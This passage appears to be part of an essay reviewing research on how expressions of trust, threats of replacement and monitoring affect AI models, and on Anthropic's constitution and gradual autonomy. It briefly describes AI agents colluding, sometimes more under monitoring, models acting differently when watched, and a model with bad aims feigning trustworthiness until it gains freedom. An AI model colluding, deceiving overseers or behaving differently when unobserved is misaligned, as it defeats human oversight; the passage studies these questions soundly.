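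The nearest is by WUJI (2026), in *Trust Over Fear*, who gave the model Claude Sonnet 4 nine debugging tasks based on real faults in a piece of software. In one condition the model received only the tasks. In another it also received instructions that expressed trust in its ability and judgement, and in a third it received threats that it would be replaced. These are the averages over five runs of all nine tasks:

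| Instructions | Steps of investigation | Problems found that the task hadn't mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6 | 38.6 |
| Trust | 48.0 | 48.2 |
| Threats | 30.8 | 42.4 |

The model did significantly better on both measures with the trusting instructions than with none, but those instructions also contained a five-step debugging method, which could explain the whole improvement. The number of extra problems did not differ statistically significantly between trust and threats. The experiment also measures thoroughness more than reliability. WUJI designed the trusting instructions, chose the tasks and decided which problems counted, and nobody independently checked how valuable the extra findings were.

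Other studies of language models and trust address different questions. In an experiment in *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* (2025), some models learned that their partner was like "a trusted confidant". This may change how much they trust but not how they react to being trusted. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025) found that in repeated trust games, models repaid trust quite differently from people.

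Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, estimated how much 20 models expect trustees to give back. They showed a model five exchanges, asked it to predict the next, generated five new exchanges from its prediction, and repeated this until the original examples no longer affected its predictions. GPT-4.1's expectations came closest to what people do, which is to return about 37% on average. When GPT-4.1 played the trustee, predictions based on these expectations had a correlation of 0.82 with what it returned. Predictions that assumed no particular expectation did almost as well, at 0.79. They did not vary how confident the trustor seemed in any of these tests.

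A proper test would give a model tasks with known answers and change only one or two sentences of the prompt. Some prompts would express confidence in the model and others doubt. Separately, some would tell it that the user will check the work and others that nobody will. Both need to vary because telling a model that nobody will check its work gives it an opportunity to cut corners as well as a sign of trust.

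Such a test would be far easier on a model than on a person. A model can start each task with no memory of the last, so the experimenter can compare the same model when it is trusted and when it is doubted. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in reliability from 90% to 93%, she would need about 1,350 tasks in each condition. *Do Influence Tactics Matter?* (2026), which examined how eight styles of persuasion affect the code that models write, used more than 123,000 pieces of code for one of its two sets of tasks.

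Research on monitoring can't fill the gap, because being unobserved isn't the same as being trusted. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports that telling AI agents they would be monitored generally reduced their collusion only slightly. In one case, there was significantly more collusion after an agent was told that its thoughts would be monitored. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) compares models told that researchers are recording and evaluating them with models told that they are completely unobserved. Models may well behave differently in these two conditions, but that wouldn't show how they respond to trust. The daughter might behave differently if she thought her parents had forgotten about her than if she thought they were counting on her.

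### Giving an AI system more autonomy

AI companies already have to decide how far to trust their models. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the character and values that Anthropic wants its model Claude to have. In it, Anthropic says it aims to give Claude more autonomy as trust increases. Meanwhile, the company asks Claude not to undermine human oversight, because training is imperfect and a model could have bad values without knowing it.

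This is close to Simpson's view that trust should normally follow evidence. But as with the baker's assistant, supervised work can't show how a model would behave alone. Widening its autonomy gradually would produce evidence about each new level of freedom at limited risk, though a model with bad aims might wait, like Watson's patient cheats, until it had enough freedom to do serious harm. Askell and colleagues also ask Claude to behave the same way whether or not anyone is testing or observing it. If a model did this, evidence from supervised work would also apply to unsupervised work, but the company would need some way other than watching the model to confirm that it did.

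Anthropic uses the constitution in training, so the document could also affect the models it describes. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that models trained on more text about misbehaving AI misbehaved more, and that text about well-behaved AI had the opposite effect. Writing that expresses trust in a model might therefore help make it trustworthy, much as McGeer hopes that trusting a teenager will make the teenager more trustworthy. But a promise of more autonomy might also teach a model that looking trustworthy is rewarded. No experiment has yet separated these two effects.

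*Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* describes some critics who find the whole constitution absurd and unnecessary, and others who think it doesn't go far enough. The essay argues that it is much too early to make the constitution hard to amend, partly because people's ability to trust Claude will change.
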